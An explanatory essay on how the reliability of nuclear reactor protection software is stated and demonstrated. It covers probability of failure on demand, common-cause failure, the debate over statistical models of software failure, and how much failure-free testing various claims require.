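# Reliability claims for nuclear protection software: what testing, experience and judgement can show

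## What a reactor protection system does and how its reliability is stated

A reactor protection system is the equipment in a nuclear power plant that detects dangerous conditions and starts a safety action, usually a rapid shutdown called a trip (or scram, in American usage). It is separate from the control system, which continually makes small adjustments to keep the reactor within its normal limits. The protection system takes readings throughout its life but rarely has to act, because action is needed only when something else in the plant has gone wrong.

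Older systems did this job with relays and simple electronics. Canada's CANDU reactors were among the first to use programmable computers for the trip decision, in the early 1980s, according to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an expert group that advised the British nuclear safety authorities. Software made it harder to determine how often the system will fail to act when needed. The company that runs the plant has to answer that question in its safety case, the evidence and argument that the plant is safe enough, and a regulator judges whether the answer is adequate.

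The UK's nuclear regulator used to be the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), part of the Health and Safety Executive. It is now the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has been an independent body under the Energy Act 2013 since 2014, according to the UK government's *Office for Nuclear Regulation post implementation review 2022*. The regulator grants site licences and attaches conditions to them, but the operator keeps the main responsibility for safety. British practice also lets the operator propose its own means of meeting a safety requirement if it can justify them, so a lot depends on what counts as a good justification.

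### One demand from start to finish

The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a common American design in enough detail to follow a shutdown through it. The version it describes uses relays, which makes the steps easy to see. In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. Suppose a plant fault reduces the flow of heat out of that water, and the pressure starts to rise.

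Four sensors measure the pressure, each feeding a separate channel with its own power supply, wiring and equipment rack. In each channel, an electronic switch compares the reading with a preset limit, 2,385 pounds per square inch in the NRC's example. When the pressure reaches the limit, the switch turns its output off.

The four channels send their outputs to two sets of voting logic, called trains. When at least two of the four channels have tripped, each train cuts the current to a coil that holds a circuit breaker closed, and the breaker opens. The two breakers are in series on the line that powers the control rod mechanisms, so either one can cut the power to every rod. Without power to hold them up, the rods fall into the core under their own weight, where they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction.

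The two-out-of-four vote is a compromise that keeps a single broken sensor from either shutting down a healthy plant or blocking a necessary shutdown. It also lets technicians test one channel while the reactor runs. They set that channel to its tripped state, and a trip in any one of the other three then completes the vote. Because electric current holds the equipment in its normal position, a loss of power tends to cause a shutdown rather than prevent one.

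Pressure is only one of the triggers. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998), an analysis of Westinghouse protection systems for the NRC, lists sixteen for a representative plant, including neutron levels, coolant flow and the water level in the steam generators. In a software-based system, computers do the comparing and voting, along with calculations that would be awkward to build from relays. Sizewell B was the first British reactor with a software-based primary protection system. It has four "guardlines" that feed a vote, according to Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*. The quantities that can trip the reactor include a computed margin against fuel overheating.

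### Faults, failures and the probability of failure on demand

The rise in pressure is a demand: an occasion on which the plant needs the protection system and the system must act. If it does not do what it should, that is a failure. A fault is something else, a defect in the software or in its specification, and it is present whether or not it has ever caused any harm. A program can carry a fault for thirty years and never receive the combination of readings that would expose it. (Nuclear engineers also use "fault" for a disturbance in the plant itself, such as a burst pipe. "Plant fault" keeps that meaning apart.)

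The usual measure of a protection system's reliability is its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails to act correctly on a randomly arising demand. Engineers write a pfd of 1 in 1,000 as 10⁻³. The figure is an average over all the kinds of demand the plant can produce, weighted by how often each kind occurs, so a system with a good pfd can still fail every time on some rare kind of demand. The pfd does not usually cover needless shutdowns, which Littlewood and colleagues treat as a lesser safety matter with a separate requirement.

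Control systems act continuously, so nobody can count the demands on them, and engineers instead state their reliability as a rate of dangerous failures per hour or per year. This rate is easy to confuse with a pfd, and ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide its inspectors use, lists the two side by side with identical numerals. A control system with a dangerous failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per year will fail about once in 1,000 years, whereas a protection system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 will fail about once in 10,000 years if the plant makes one demand on it every ten years. For the same reason, the aircraft industry's target of a one-in-a-billion failure probability per hour is not directly comparable with any pfd.

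### From a pfd to an accident frequency

A pfd on its own says nothing about how often accidents will happen. For that, engineers put it into a probabilistic safety analysis (PSA), a model of the whole plant that combines the events that can start an accident with the failures of the equipment that should stop it. The basic step is a multiplication:

frequency of unprotected events = frequency of the plant fault × pfd

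If a plant fault occurs about once in ten years and the protection system has a pfd of 1 in 10,000, the expected rate of unprotected events is 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 per year, or one in 100,000 years. The chance of such an event during forty years of operation is about 1 in 2,500. If the true pfd is 1 in 1,000, the chance rises to about 1 in 250.

An unprotected event may not lead to a release of radioactivity, since the operators may shut the reactor down by hand and other equipment may limit the damage. A full PSA lists the plant faults, follows each one through the systems that might stop it, and adds up the frequencies of the sequences that end in serious damage or a release.

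The NRC training text reports that failure of the protection system contributed 6.3% to the core-damage sequences at Surry and 1.3% at Sequoyah, two American plants. It also gives a "risk achievement factor", the multiple by which the calculated risk would rise if the system never worked. This was 1,300 at Surry and 450 at Sequoyah. The small percentages therefore depend on a very low probability of failure on demand (pfd), and if that number is wrong, the plant's whole risk estimate is wrong too.

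Analysts can also work the calculation backwards, raising the pfd in the model until the plant's risk passes the tolerable level, to find the minimum reliability the system needs. Littlewood and colleagues describe this as useful because the reliability of a computer-based system is so hard to measure. The calculation sets a requirement but does not show that any particular software meets it.

Where a plant has two protection systems, multiplying their probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) is legitimate only if the failure of one system makes the failure of the other no more likely. Sizewell B's figure of 1 in 10 million, obtained by multiplying 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 10,000, depends on this condition.

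### Why redundancy helps less than it seems to

The same condition applies to the channels inside one system. Suppose that each of four channels has a 1 in 100 chance of being out of action when a demand comes, and that the channels fail independently. A two-out-of-four vote fails only if at least three channels are out of action, which has a probability of about 4 in a million. The system is therefore far more reliable than any one channel, provided that nothing disables several of them at once.

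Advisers to the American regulators began to doubt that proviso in 1969. Until then, analysts had put the frequency of a plant disturbance without a shutdown below one in a million per year because the designs were redundant, and had left such events out of the cases that plants had to withstand. The advisers were worried about common-cause failure, in which several channels or components fail together for one shared reason.

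On 22 and 25 February 1983, both trip breakers at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey failed to open when they received an automatic signal. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance of the relays that should have released the breakers. The signal on 25 February was valid, triggered by low water in a steam generator, and operators shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later, according to the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983). Either breaker alone could have shut the reactor down, but the same poor maintenance had affected both.

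Later records support this. Eide and colleagues reviewed about 15,000 event reports from American Westinghouse plants for 1984 to 1995. They found no failure of a whole protection system, so they estimated failure probabilities for the components and combined them in a fault tree, a diagram of which component failures would together defeat the system. For the main design they studied, with no credit for operators acting by hand, the estimated pfd was about 2.2 in 100,000. Common-cause failures made up roughly 95% of it, and independent failures, which redundancy handles well, contributed little. Nearly half of the total came from a single pair of circuit cards, one in each train. In 1989, maintenance work had disabled both cards at one plant while it was shut down.

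All of that concerns hardware, whose parts wear out at different times. Software does not wear out, but if every channel runs the same program, every channel has the same faults. ONR notes that simple redundancy brings only a limited improvement, which is challenging to prove, because each copy may receive the same input values. If one demand in 1,000 exposes a fault, all four channels can fail on it together, and the system is then no better than a single channel. The copies' inputs may differ slightly because their sensors do, and ONR also advises against running redundant parts in step unless there is a safety advantage in it. These differences may save the system from a fault that depends on exact values or timing, but they will not help if the specification was wrong.

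The remedy is diversity, which means adding a second system that does the same job by different means, preferably simple hardware with no software. It is harder to judge how much credit a second program deserves, because different programmers can make related mistakes.

### Cautious bounds and best estimates

Nobody knows a pfd exactly, so a complete statement of one includes a confidence level. If engineers claim with 99% confidence that a pfd is below 1 in 10,000, they mean that their method, used repeatedly on fresh evidence, would give a true bound at least 99 times in 100. A figure at 50% confidence is a best estimate, a central figure that makes no allowance for the evidence being favourable by chance.

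ONR wants the claims in a safety case to be at 95% to 99% confidence, but a PSA should normally use best estimates. One purpose of a PSA is to show whether any class of accident contributes more than its share to the risk, and a cautious margin on only some of the numbers would distort that comparison. The confidence level can make a large difference. By ONR's figures, showing a pfd of 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 tests without a failure at 99% confidence and about 7,000 at 50%.

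So one system can properly have two figures, a best estimate and a high-confidence claim. In a PSA, ONR will in some circumstances accept a best estimate below 1 in 10,000, but it treats 1 in 10,000 as the best high-confidence claim for any single computer-based system. A figure of "1 in 10,000" with no confidence level is therefore ambiguous. The Westinghouse results show the same gap in a different statistical form. The mean estimate was about 1 failure in 45,000 demands, but under the model there was a 5% chance that the failure probability was higher than about 1 in 17,500.

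Eide and colleagues could calculate such a range because sensors, relays and breakers have long failure records. A newly written program has no such record, so ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on how well people built and checked it, with support from numerical evidence such as statistical testing.

The international standard IEC 61508 defines safety integrity levels (SILs) as ranges of the probability of failure on demand (pfd). SIL 1 covers pfds from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10, and each higher level lowers the range by a factor of ten, ending with SIL 4, which covers 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000. The standard also recommends development and checking methods for each level, but following them does not measure the pfd.

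## Whether software failures can be treated as random

A probability of failure on demand treats failure as a matter of chance. This is uncontroversial for relays and breakers, because metal corrodes, contacts wear and new parts differ slightly from one another. Copies of a program, however, are identical and do not age. Given the same inputs and the same contents of memory, a program will produce the same output today and in thirty years.

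Many engineers conclude that a failure probability for software is meaningless. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue this in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They write that mechanical engineers want a reliability figure for a system's software because they have one for every other component, but that the only possible values are 1 and 0. On this view, a figure such as 1 in 10,000 describes nothing in the program.

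Some standards also cast doubt on numerical reliability claims for software. The committee behind DO-178C, the civil aviation software standard, declined to give guidance on predicting software reliability because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". ONR quotes the nuclear standard IEC 61513, in which software reliability "is usually a qualitative measure", although ONR's own safety principles highly recommend statistical testing. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software sets out a common position of regulators and their technical advisers in nine countries. It states that nobody can precisely measure the reliability of a computer-based system, and that estimates usually come from expert judgement. IEC 61508, however, includes a table of how many failure-free demands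 support each safety integrity level.

### Where the chance comes in

Engineers call hardware failures "random" and software failures "systematic". Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, thinks these words have caused much of the difficulty in deciding whether software failures can be treated as random. A software failure is systematic in that it recurs whenever the exact circumstances that triggered it recur. When those circumstances will arise is a separate question, and the answer depends on the plant.

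Each demand the plant could produce is a particular set of sensor readings changing over seconds or minutes. A fault causes the program to fail on a particular set of these demands, called a failure region, and on no others. The failure regions stay the same until somebody edits the program, but nobody can predict which demand will come next. The pfd is the probability that it falls in a failure region.

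Take an invented program with two faults. A sensor fault makes it fail if the pressure rises while technicians have one sensor out of service, and 1 in 2,000 demands are of this kind. A timing fault makes it fail if two readings cross their limits within the same few thousandths of a second, which happens in 1 in 50,000 demands. If the two regions do not overlap, then

pfd = 0.0005 + 0.00002 = 0.00052, or about 1 in 1,900.

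This calculation does not require the program to behave randomly. Over 1,000 independent demands, the chance of at least one failure is about 41%, nearly all of it due to the sensor fault. The chance of meeting the timing fault is 2%. If programmers repair the sensor fault without affecting anything else, the pfd drops to 1 in 50,000. If the fault remains and the plant's staff take sensors out of service so often that demands that trigger it become ten times as common, the pfd rises to about 1 in 200, even though the code is unchanged. A pfd therefore applies to a program in a particular setting, and tests have to reproduce that setting.

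Real faults differ in size far more than these two. Littlewood reprints data that Adams published in 1984 on large IBM systems. A fault in the most conspicuous class appeared about once in 19 months of running. About a third of all the faults were so small that each would appear about once in 5,000 years. A program can therefore contain many faults and still have a low pfd, so the number of faults is a poor guide to how often it will fail.

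Software does not wear out. It is pure design, as Littlewood (1996) puts it in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, and all its faults are human mistakes. The hardware theory of physical decay therefore does not apply to it, but knowing where the faults come from does not make the next demand any more predictable.

### Not knowing the demands and not knowing the faults

In practice, engineers do not know which inputs a program will receive or which inputs would make it fail, and Littlewood treats these as separate kinds of uncertainty. The first would remain even if someone had a perfect list of the faults in the invented program. They still could not say whether it will fail next time, only that the chance is 1 in 1,900. Testing, analysis or proof can reduce the second, because the faults are already in the code.

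Daniels and Tudor's "1 or 0" describes this ignorance of the faults fairly well, since the program either contains the timing fault or does not. But an operator who does not know which still has to enter a number in the plant's risk model. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 70% chance that the program has no faults and a 30% chance that it has both faults described above. The engineer's probability of failure on the next demand is then 0.3 × 0.00052, or about 1 in 6,400.

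The figure of 1 in 6,400 is reasonable for a single demand, but the true pfd is either zero or 1 in 1,900. The faults, if they exist, are present for every demand in the life of the plant, and in every other plant that runs the same program under the same conditions. A mistaken belief about the code therefore doesn't average out over many plants and years the way bad luck with the demands tends to.

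Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, suspects that the critics think of probability as a property of the software itself. Statisticians mostly use the word for either a long-run proportion or a degree of belief. The 1 in 1,900 is a proportion of demands, and the 70% is a degree of belief about the code. Both are compatible with the program being deterministic.

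### The conditions for the usual models

The standard model for a system that acts on demand is the Bernoulli process, a series of trials that each end in success or failure, like repeated tosses of one coin. Each outcome must be independent of earlier ones, and the probability of failure must stay the same. If both conditions hold, analysts can multiply the probabilities of success on successive demands to work out how many tests a claim needs.

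Ladkin adds that engineers must first define a trial, which needs a known starting state, an input that calls for action, and an outcome. His example is a simplified shutdown device with a single input line. If the line stays high for a set time, the device must issue a shutdown command, and its memory is then reset to zero before it returns to service. The device therefore starts each demand in the same state.

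The Poisson process is the corresponding model for failures that can happen at any moment, such as a needless shutdown. It assumes that failures occur at a constant average rate and that the numbers of failures in non-overlapping periods are independent. If the rate is λ per hour, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt).

Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, find the Bernoulli conditions plausible for reactor protection. Demands are rare, so the outcome of one should not affect the outcome of another a year later, and there are good arguments that the pfd stays roughly constant for some time. They report that the nuclear scientists and engineers they have worked with widely accept the model. But the model is an assumption about a particular kind of plant and program, and it can fail in several ways.

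Daniels and Tudor describe a program that keeps a 16-bit counter in memory and adds one to it every time it runs. The program works 65,535 times, but on the next run the counter wraps round to zero and the output is wrong. It would pass the roughly 46,000 tests needed to claim with high confidence that its probability of failure is no more than 1 in 10,000, even though it is certain to fail later.

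Ladkin replies that the runs were never Bernoulli trials, because each depends on how many came before, and that programmers who want independent runs reset the memory. Littlewood and Strigini say that guidance on testing software with memory has been public since their 1997 work for the European Space Agency. These replies are enough to defend the mathematics, but the problem is harder to solve in a power plant, where protection software may run for months between demands, reading its sensors all the while. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after about 50 days. Testers who restart the system before each simulated demand and run it for ten minutes will never see that overflow, however many tests they do. Their trials may satisfy the Bernoulli conditions, but they don't start from the state the software would be in after months of operation.

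Daniels and Tudor disagree with Ladkin about duration for the same reason. They argue that running a million copies for an hour each gives no information about the second hour. Ladkin sees no relevant difference between a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies. He is right if every trial starts from the same state, but if the state drifts as the program runs, Daniels and Tudor are right.

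**Clustered demands.** Suppose a sticking valve raises the pressure, the reactor trips, the operators restart it, and the valve sticks again. The new demand is nearly a copy of the old one, so if the software failed the first time, it will very probably fail again. The Salem breakers, which failed on two shutdown signals three days apart, are a hardware example of how close together demands can come. Clustering need not change the long-run probability of failure on demand (pfd), but it makes failures occur in clusters. For the same reason, a thousand near-identical tests provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

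**Changes to the software.** A repair may remove a failure region, leave it in place or create a new one, and the earlier record sets no limit on the size of a new one. Littlewood's cautious rule is to treat the repaired program as new and count only failure-free operation since the last repair. Daniels and Tudor, though in the other camp, hold nearly the same view. They would limit a claim to the version that engineers tested, on the same hardware, unless the engineers can justify carrying earlier results over.

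Sampling every input properly is sound advice, but it only helps with the inputs that people know about. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then break down. Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook sampling mistake, since the date is an input and the sample contained no leap day. Ladkin agrees, but he passes on a story that supports Daniels and Tudor. Experimenters took a ship through an area of the North Sea where satellite navigation signals were jammed, and its radar stopped working. The manufacturer said the radar did not use those signals, but one small component, bought from another supplier, used them for timing.

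### Misuse, or a rough but useful number

Daniels and Tudor call the Bernoulli model of software "fundamentally flawed". Their examples support only the narrower claim that engineers can easily apply it where its conditions do not hold, and this happens in practice. Ladkin says that safety consultants have many stories of clients who want to look up their operating record in the IEC 61508 table and read off a reliability. Daniels and Tudor themselves allow that the model may suit a software interlock built from pure logic with no memory. The basic trip decision in a protection system, which compares readings with limits and takes a vote, is similar to such an interlock, though filters, timers and computed margins make it less so.

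Daniels and Tudor instead propose formal proof and good development practice, and cite the record of airliners as support. They write that in nearly thirty years nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to DO-178B software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini answer that this is itself a statistical argument, though a loose one. It also leaves out accidents in which the software met its specification but the specification was unsafe, as Daniels and Tudor say happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The failure-region account can include such faults if whoever judges the tests considers what the plant needed as well as what was specified.

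Refusing to quantify software reliability can also misdirect effort. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, imagines a system that fails if part C fails, or if a software part A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B has a failure rate of 1 in 100 and C of 1 in 100,000. Analysts who do not want to quantify software sometimes enter an absurdly low figure for A, such as 10⁻³¹. The combination of A and B then adds almost nothing to the total, and all the effort goes into improving C. If the evidence for A supports only 1 in 100, A and B together contribute 1 in 10,000, ten times as much as C, and the effort was misdirected. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would have been enough to show this.

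Ashmore also describes cases where the question of randomness hardly arises because every input can be tested. One automated test set-up ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that rate, a 32-core machine could test a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags on all of its roughly 134 million input combinations within a day. This would find every failure region if the program keeps no memory of earlier inputs and the check on its answers is right. Protection software that follows many changing readings over time has far too many possible inputs to test them all, and Ashmore does not expect quantification to be practical for every program.

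American advisers took the same position on risk models. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) acknowledged a controversy over "whether software fails randomly", but concluded that a plant's risk model should include a failure probability for software, because leaving it out amounts to assuming that software never fails. One committee member, Nancy Leveson, did not accept the further conclusion that such probabilities are much like those for other rare events. About a decade later, a panel that Brookhaven National Laboratory convened for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed on a "philosophical basis" for including them. The panellists were specialists in software reliability or risk modelling, so their agreement does not show that sceptics have changed their minds. Agreeing in principle to include a probability also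 does not provide a good estimate of it. Consultants who reviewed 52 documents for ONR concluded that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

Jones (2015) raised an objection that is harder to answer than the one about determinism. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) had tried to improve on the sparse guidance that accompanies the IEC 61508 table. In a mailing-list thread of the same name, Jones complained that the paper's mathematics works only if the data happen to have the right properties, and said that engineers should first find out what distribution their data follow. They usually cannot do this for safety-critical software, because the record they hope for contains no failures and therefore no pattern to examine. They have to argue for independence and a constant pfd from the design, by showing that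 the program is in a known state when each demand arrives and reads nothing they have not accounted for. Partly for this reason, Ladkin considers it generally unacceptable to build safety-critical software on library functions that nobody has analysed.

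## How much failure-free testing a reliability claim needs

Suppose engineers can justify treating demands as independent and the pfd as constant. A little algebra then gives the number of tests that a claim needs. A program with a pfd of p passes one test with probability 1 − p, so the probability that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Passing 1,000 tests in a row is weak evidence for a claimed pfd of 1 in 1,000, because a program with a slightly worse pfd would still have about a 37% chance of passing them all.

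To claim at 99% confidence that the pfd is below p, engineers choose n so that a program with a pfd of p or worse would have at most a 1% chance of passing every test. If α is the chance of a lucky pass that they will tolerate (0.01 here), they need (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

n ≈ −ln(α) / p

The top of this fraction is about 0.7 for 50% confidence, 3 for 95% and 4.6 for 99%.

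| Claimed bound on the pfd | Confidence | Tests with no failure | Tests with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 693 | about 1,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 4,603 | about 6,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 6,932 | about 16,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 46,050 | about 66,400 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, while claiming a pfd ten times lower takes ten times as many. The number of tests needed does not depend on the size of the program or the number of possible inputs, because the tests are a random sample of the demands.

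A program must be much more reliable than the claim to be likely to pass. With a true pfd of 1 in 10,000, it has only a 1% chance of passing all 46,050 tests. To have a 90% chance, it needs a true pfd of about 1 in 437,000, which is about 44 times lower than the claimed pfd.

Published tables that apply the rule to safety integrity levels differ by a factor of ten. For SIL 4, the IEC 61508 table, which Daniels and Tudor reprint, requires 460,000 failure-free demands at 99% confidence, enough to show the lowest pfd in the range, 1 in 100,000. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives 46,000, enough to show only the highest, 1 in 10,000.

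### When a test fails

If one test fails, the calculation must use the probability of at most one failure, which is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. For a claim of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, this raises the number of tests required from 46,050 to about 66,400. An unnoticed failure weakens the claim just as much, but it isn't counted. If testers miss one failure in 46,050 tests, the tests support only about 94% confidence. Ladkin therefore makes perfect failure detection a condition of using the method.

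In practice, developers repair any fault that testing reveals in a protection system, and the question is how many tests the repaired program should then pass. A cautious rule is to treat it as new and repeat the original test. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, show that this rule can be too lenient. A developer who keeps resubmitting a program will pass eventually, even without fixing anything. A program with a true pfd of 1 in 1,000 has about an even chance of passing the 4,603-test trial at least once in 69 attempts. An early failure is also evidence that the developers may be less competent, or the job more difficult, than was thought, and starting again from zero ignores that evidence.

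Littlewood and Wright instead count every test and every failure since the beginning. For a claim of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, a program that fails on its 1,000th test must pass about 5,600 more after the repair. If the first failure comes just before the end of the original trial, about 2,000 more are enough. They give no credit for removing the fault, because it may have been tiny. But they also don't allow for a repair that introduces a worse fault, and they acknowledge that this makes their rules less cautious than they should be.

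### What a run of passes predicts

An operator wants to know how likely the system is to work the next time it is needed, or the next hundred times. A confidence bound does not give this probability, because it does not limit how far the true probability of failure on demand (pfd) could exceed the bound.

Bayesian statistics can answer the question directly, but it requires a prior, which is a probability distribution for the pfd before any testing. The usual choice for someone who claims to know nothing is the uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n passes, the probability density of the pfd at p is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that the pfd lies below some bound b is then 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹, which is the earlier rule with n + 1 in place of n. The Bayesian method therefore needs 4,602 tests, one fewer than the 4,603 required by the earlier rule.

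Averaging (1 − p)ᵐ over that density gives the chance that the next m demands all succeed:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is just over one half, so a program that has passed n tests has only about an even chance of passing n more. After 4,602 passes, the chance of surviving another 1,000 demands is 82%, and the chance is at least 99% only for the next 46. Littlewood and Wright think safety requirements should be stated this way, as the chance of surviving a given number of future demands. Under such a requirement, every failure also adds to the testing needed. If a program fails on test 4,602 and the target is a 99% chance of surviving 46 demands, it must then pass 4,627 more tests, slightly more than the original trial.

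The uniform prior is far too pessimistic for professionally built software, because it gives a 50% chance that the program fails on more than half of all demands. An engineer with good reasons to expect better can start from a stronger prior and run fewer tests, but the conclusion then depends more on the engineer's belief and less on testing. Suppose the engineer's belief is as strong as if the program had already passed 40,000 tests. The engineer is then 98% sure, before any real tests, that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000, and about 6,000 failure-free tests raise that to 99%.

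Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a starker example for a system that runs continuously. They ask what an observer must believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours. Under the priors they tried, the observer already gave it a 46% to 50% chance before the test, so the test added almost nothing.

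Such a belief needs evidence of its own, and the developer's record is the obvious source. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in each of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next project succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. This estimate is generous, since it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody has established the old systems' reliability. Using the record as a prior and then adding a long failure-free test helps, but not dramatically. Later researchers have looked for priors that assume as little as possible. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that, with such methods, relatively high prior confidence in a driverless car could reduce the required failure-free mileage to a feasible level.

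### The aviation target

The claims that worried Littlewood and Strigini came mainly from civil aviation, where the usual target for a catastrophic failure condition is less than one in a billion per hour of flight. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this number comes from an overall goal of less than one fatal accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours, and an assumption that a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause one. The target is reasonable for a whole fleet. Even if it is met, Littlewood and Strigini cite a chance of about 1 in 10 that at least one such failure will happen among 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

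The same testing rule applies to a system that runs continuously, with hours in place of demands. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion per hour at 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years on one unit. If nothing is known about the system beforehand, it takes a billion hours of failure-free testing to give a 50% chance that the system will run for another billion hours without failing.

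In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar result by a different route in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculate how long testers would wait for the first failure if the probability of failure were one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, a target ten times stricter per hour. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one unit on test, 114,000 years with ten units, and 114 years with 10,000 units. A trial that stops at the first failure also distinguishes poorly between good and bad systems. To limit the chance of rejecting a good system to 5% and the chance of accepting one ten times worse to 1%, testers would have to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 units. By their calculations, models that extrapolate from past repairs do not shorten the testing nearly enough.

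Systems that rarely receive inputs are an exception, which is important for nuclear plants. Testing time depends on how many inputs the system handles rather than on its hours of operation. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so an hour of flying takes about an hour to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a testing time of 1.3 years for the same target. At one input a month, it gives 16 days. They set such systems aside because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and are not normally classed as real-time.

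A reactor protection system may face a demand only once a year or less, but testers can simulate one in minutes. At ten minutes each, the 46,050 tests needed to claim 1 failure in 10,000 demands would take one test rig about 320 days, or ten rigs about a month. That is expensive but possible. At the same speed, a claim of 1 failure in 10 million demands would take one rig nearly 900 years.

### Calculating reliability from parts or multiple versions

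The Westinghouse analysts calculated the reliability of a whole system from the records of its parts. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this can work for software. Analysts usually take their model of the system from its design, so they assume that the program's modules pass control to one another as the designer intended. The model therefore leaves out any mistake in the design or omission from the specification.

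The more ambitious version of the idea is to have separate teams write several programs to the same specification and have the programs vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions, where the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each version fails on one execution in a million, independently of the others, then two or more fail together about 3 times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the system fails about once in 93 million hours. Testers could support the one-in-a-million figure for each version in under two months, so a few months of testing seems enough to support an extremely strong claim.

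That strength depends entirely on assuming that the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, the same three versions could have a failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour. Testing cannot settle the matter, because testers would have to measure how often versions fail together, which is the very small rate they were trying to avoid measuring. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and anyone who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

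There is also direct evidence against independence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason this can happen even when the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so a failure by one version suggests that the input is hard and that another version may fail on it too. They accept that multiple versions improve reliability. But it is hard to know by how much, and an experiment with programs that fail often enough to study cannot establish how rarely much better programs fail together.

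### What testing cannot show

These arguments show that no feasible amount of testing before a flight control system enters service can demonstrate that it fails less than once in a billion hours. They do not show that the system is unreliable, or that nobody can build one that good. Littlewood and Strigini say that a team might succeed, but that nobody would know until the product had seen very extensive use.

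Butler and Finelli were more pessimistic, writing that major disasters were almost certain to become more frequent without a major change in design and verification methods. The record in airliners has been much better than that. According to a message in the mailing-list thread *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, accident statistics imply that critical computer systems of the Airbus A320 generation have failed about once per 100 million hours, over hundreds of millions of hours. In their 2022 reply to Daniels and Tudor, Littlewood and Strigini call the record extraordinarily impressive and allow that aircraft software may have achieved ultra-high reliability, but they still expect that nobody will be able to demonstrate such levels in advance.

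Regulators nevertheless have to decide before the first passenger flight. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests how the decision might be defended. An aircraft type may make between 100 million and a billion flights in its lifetime, and flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. But on the first day the regulator needs confidence only in perhaps six months of flying by a small fleet, not in the whole lifetime. A strong belief that the software has no dangerous faults, together with the flight tests, may be enough for that. Six months without a failure then supports confidence in the next six, with more aircraft, so the early passenger flights are part of the test. The paper proposes experiments to find out whether the numbers support this argument and whether certifiers find it plausible.

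In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged the basic message of their first paper still valid after twenty years. They also complained that people on both sides had misused it. Some cited it to excuse aviation's practice of certifying software without a numerical demonstration. Others wrongly claimed that it had proposed a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 on what testing can support. The limit depends on the system and the budget, and they called it absurd to apply the same one to everything from a nuclear protection system, which might in principle be a few lines of code, to air traffic control.

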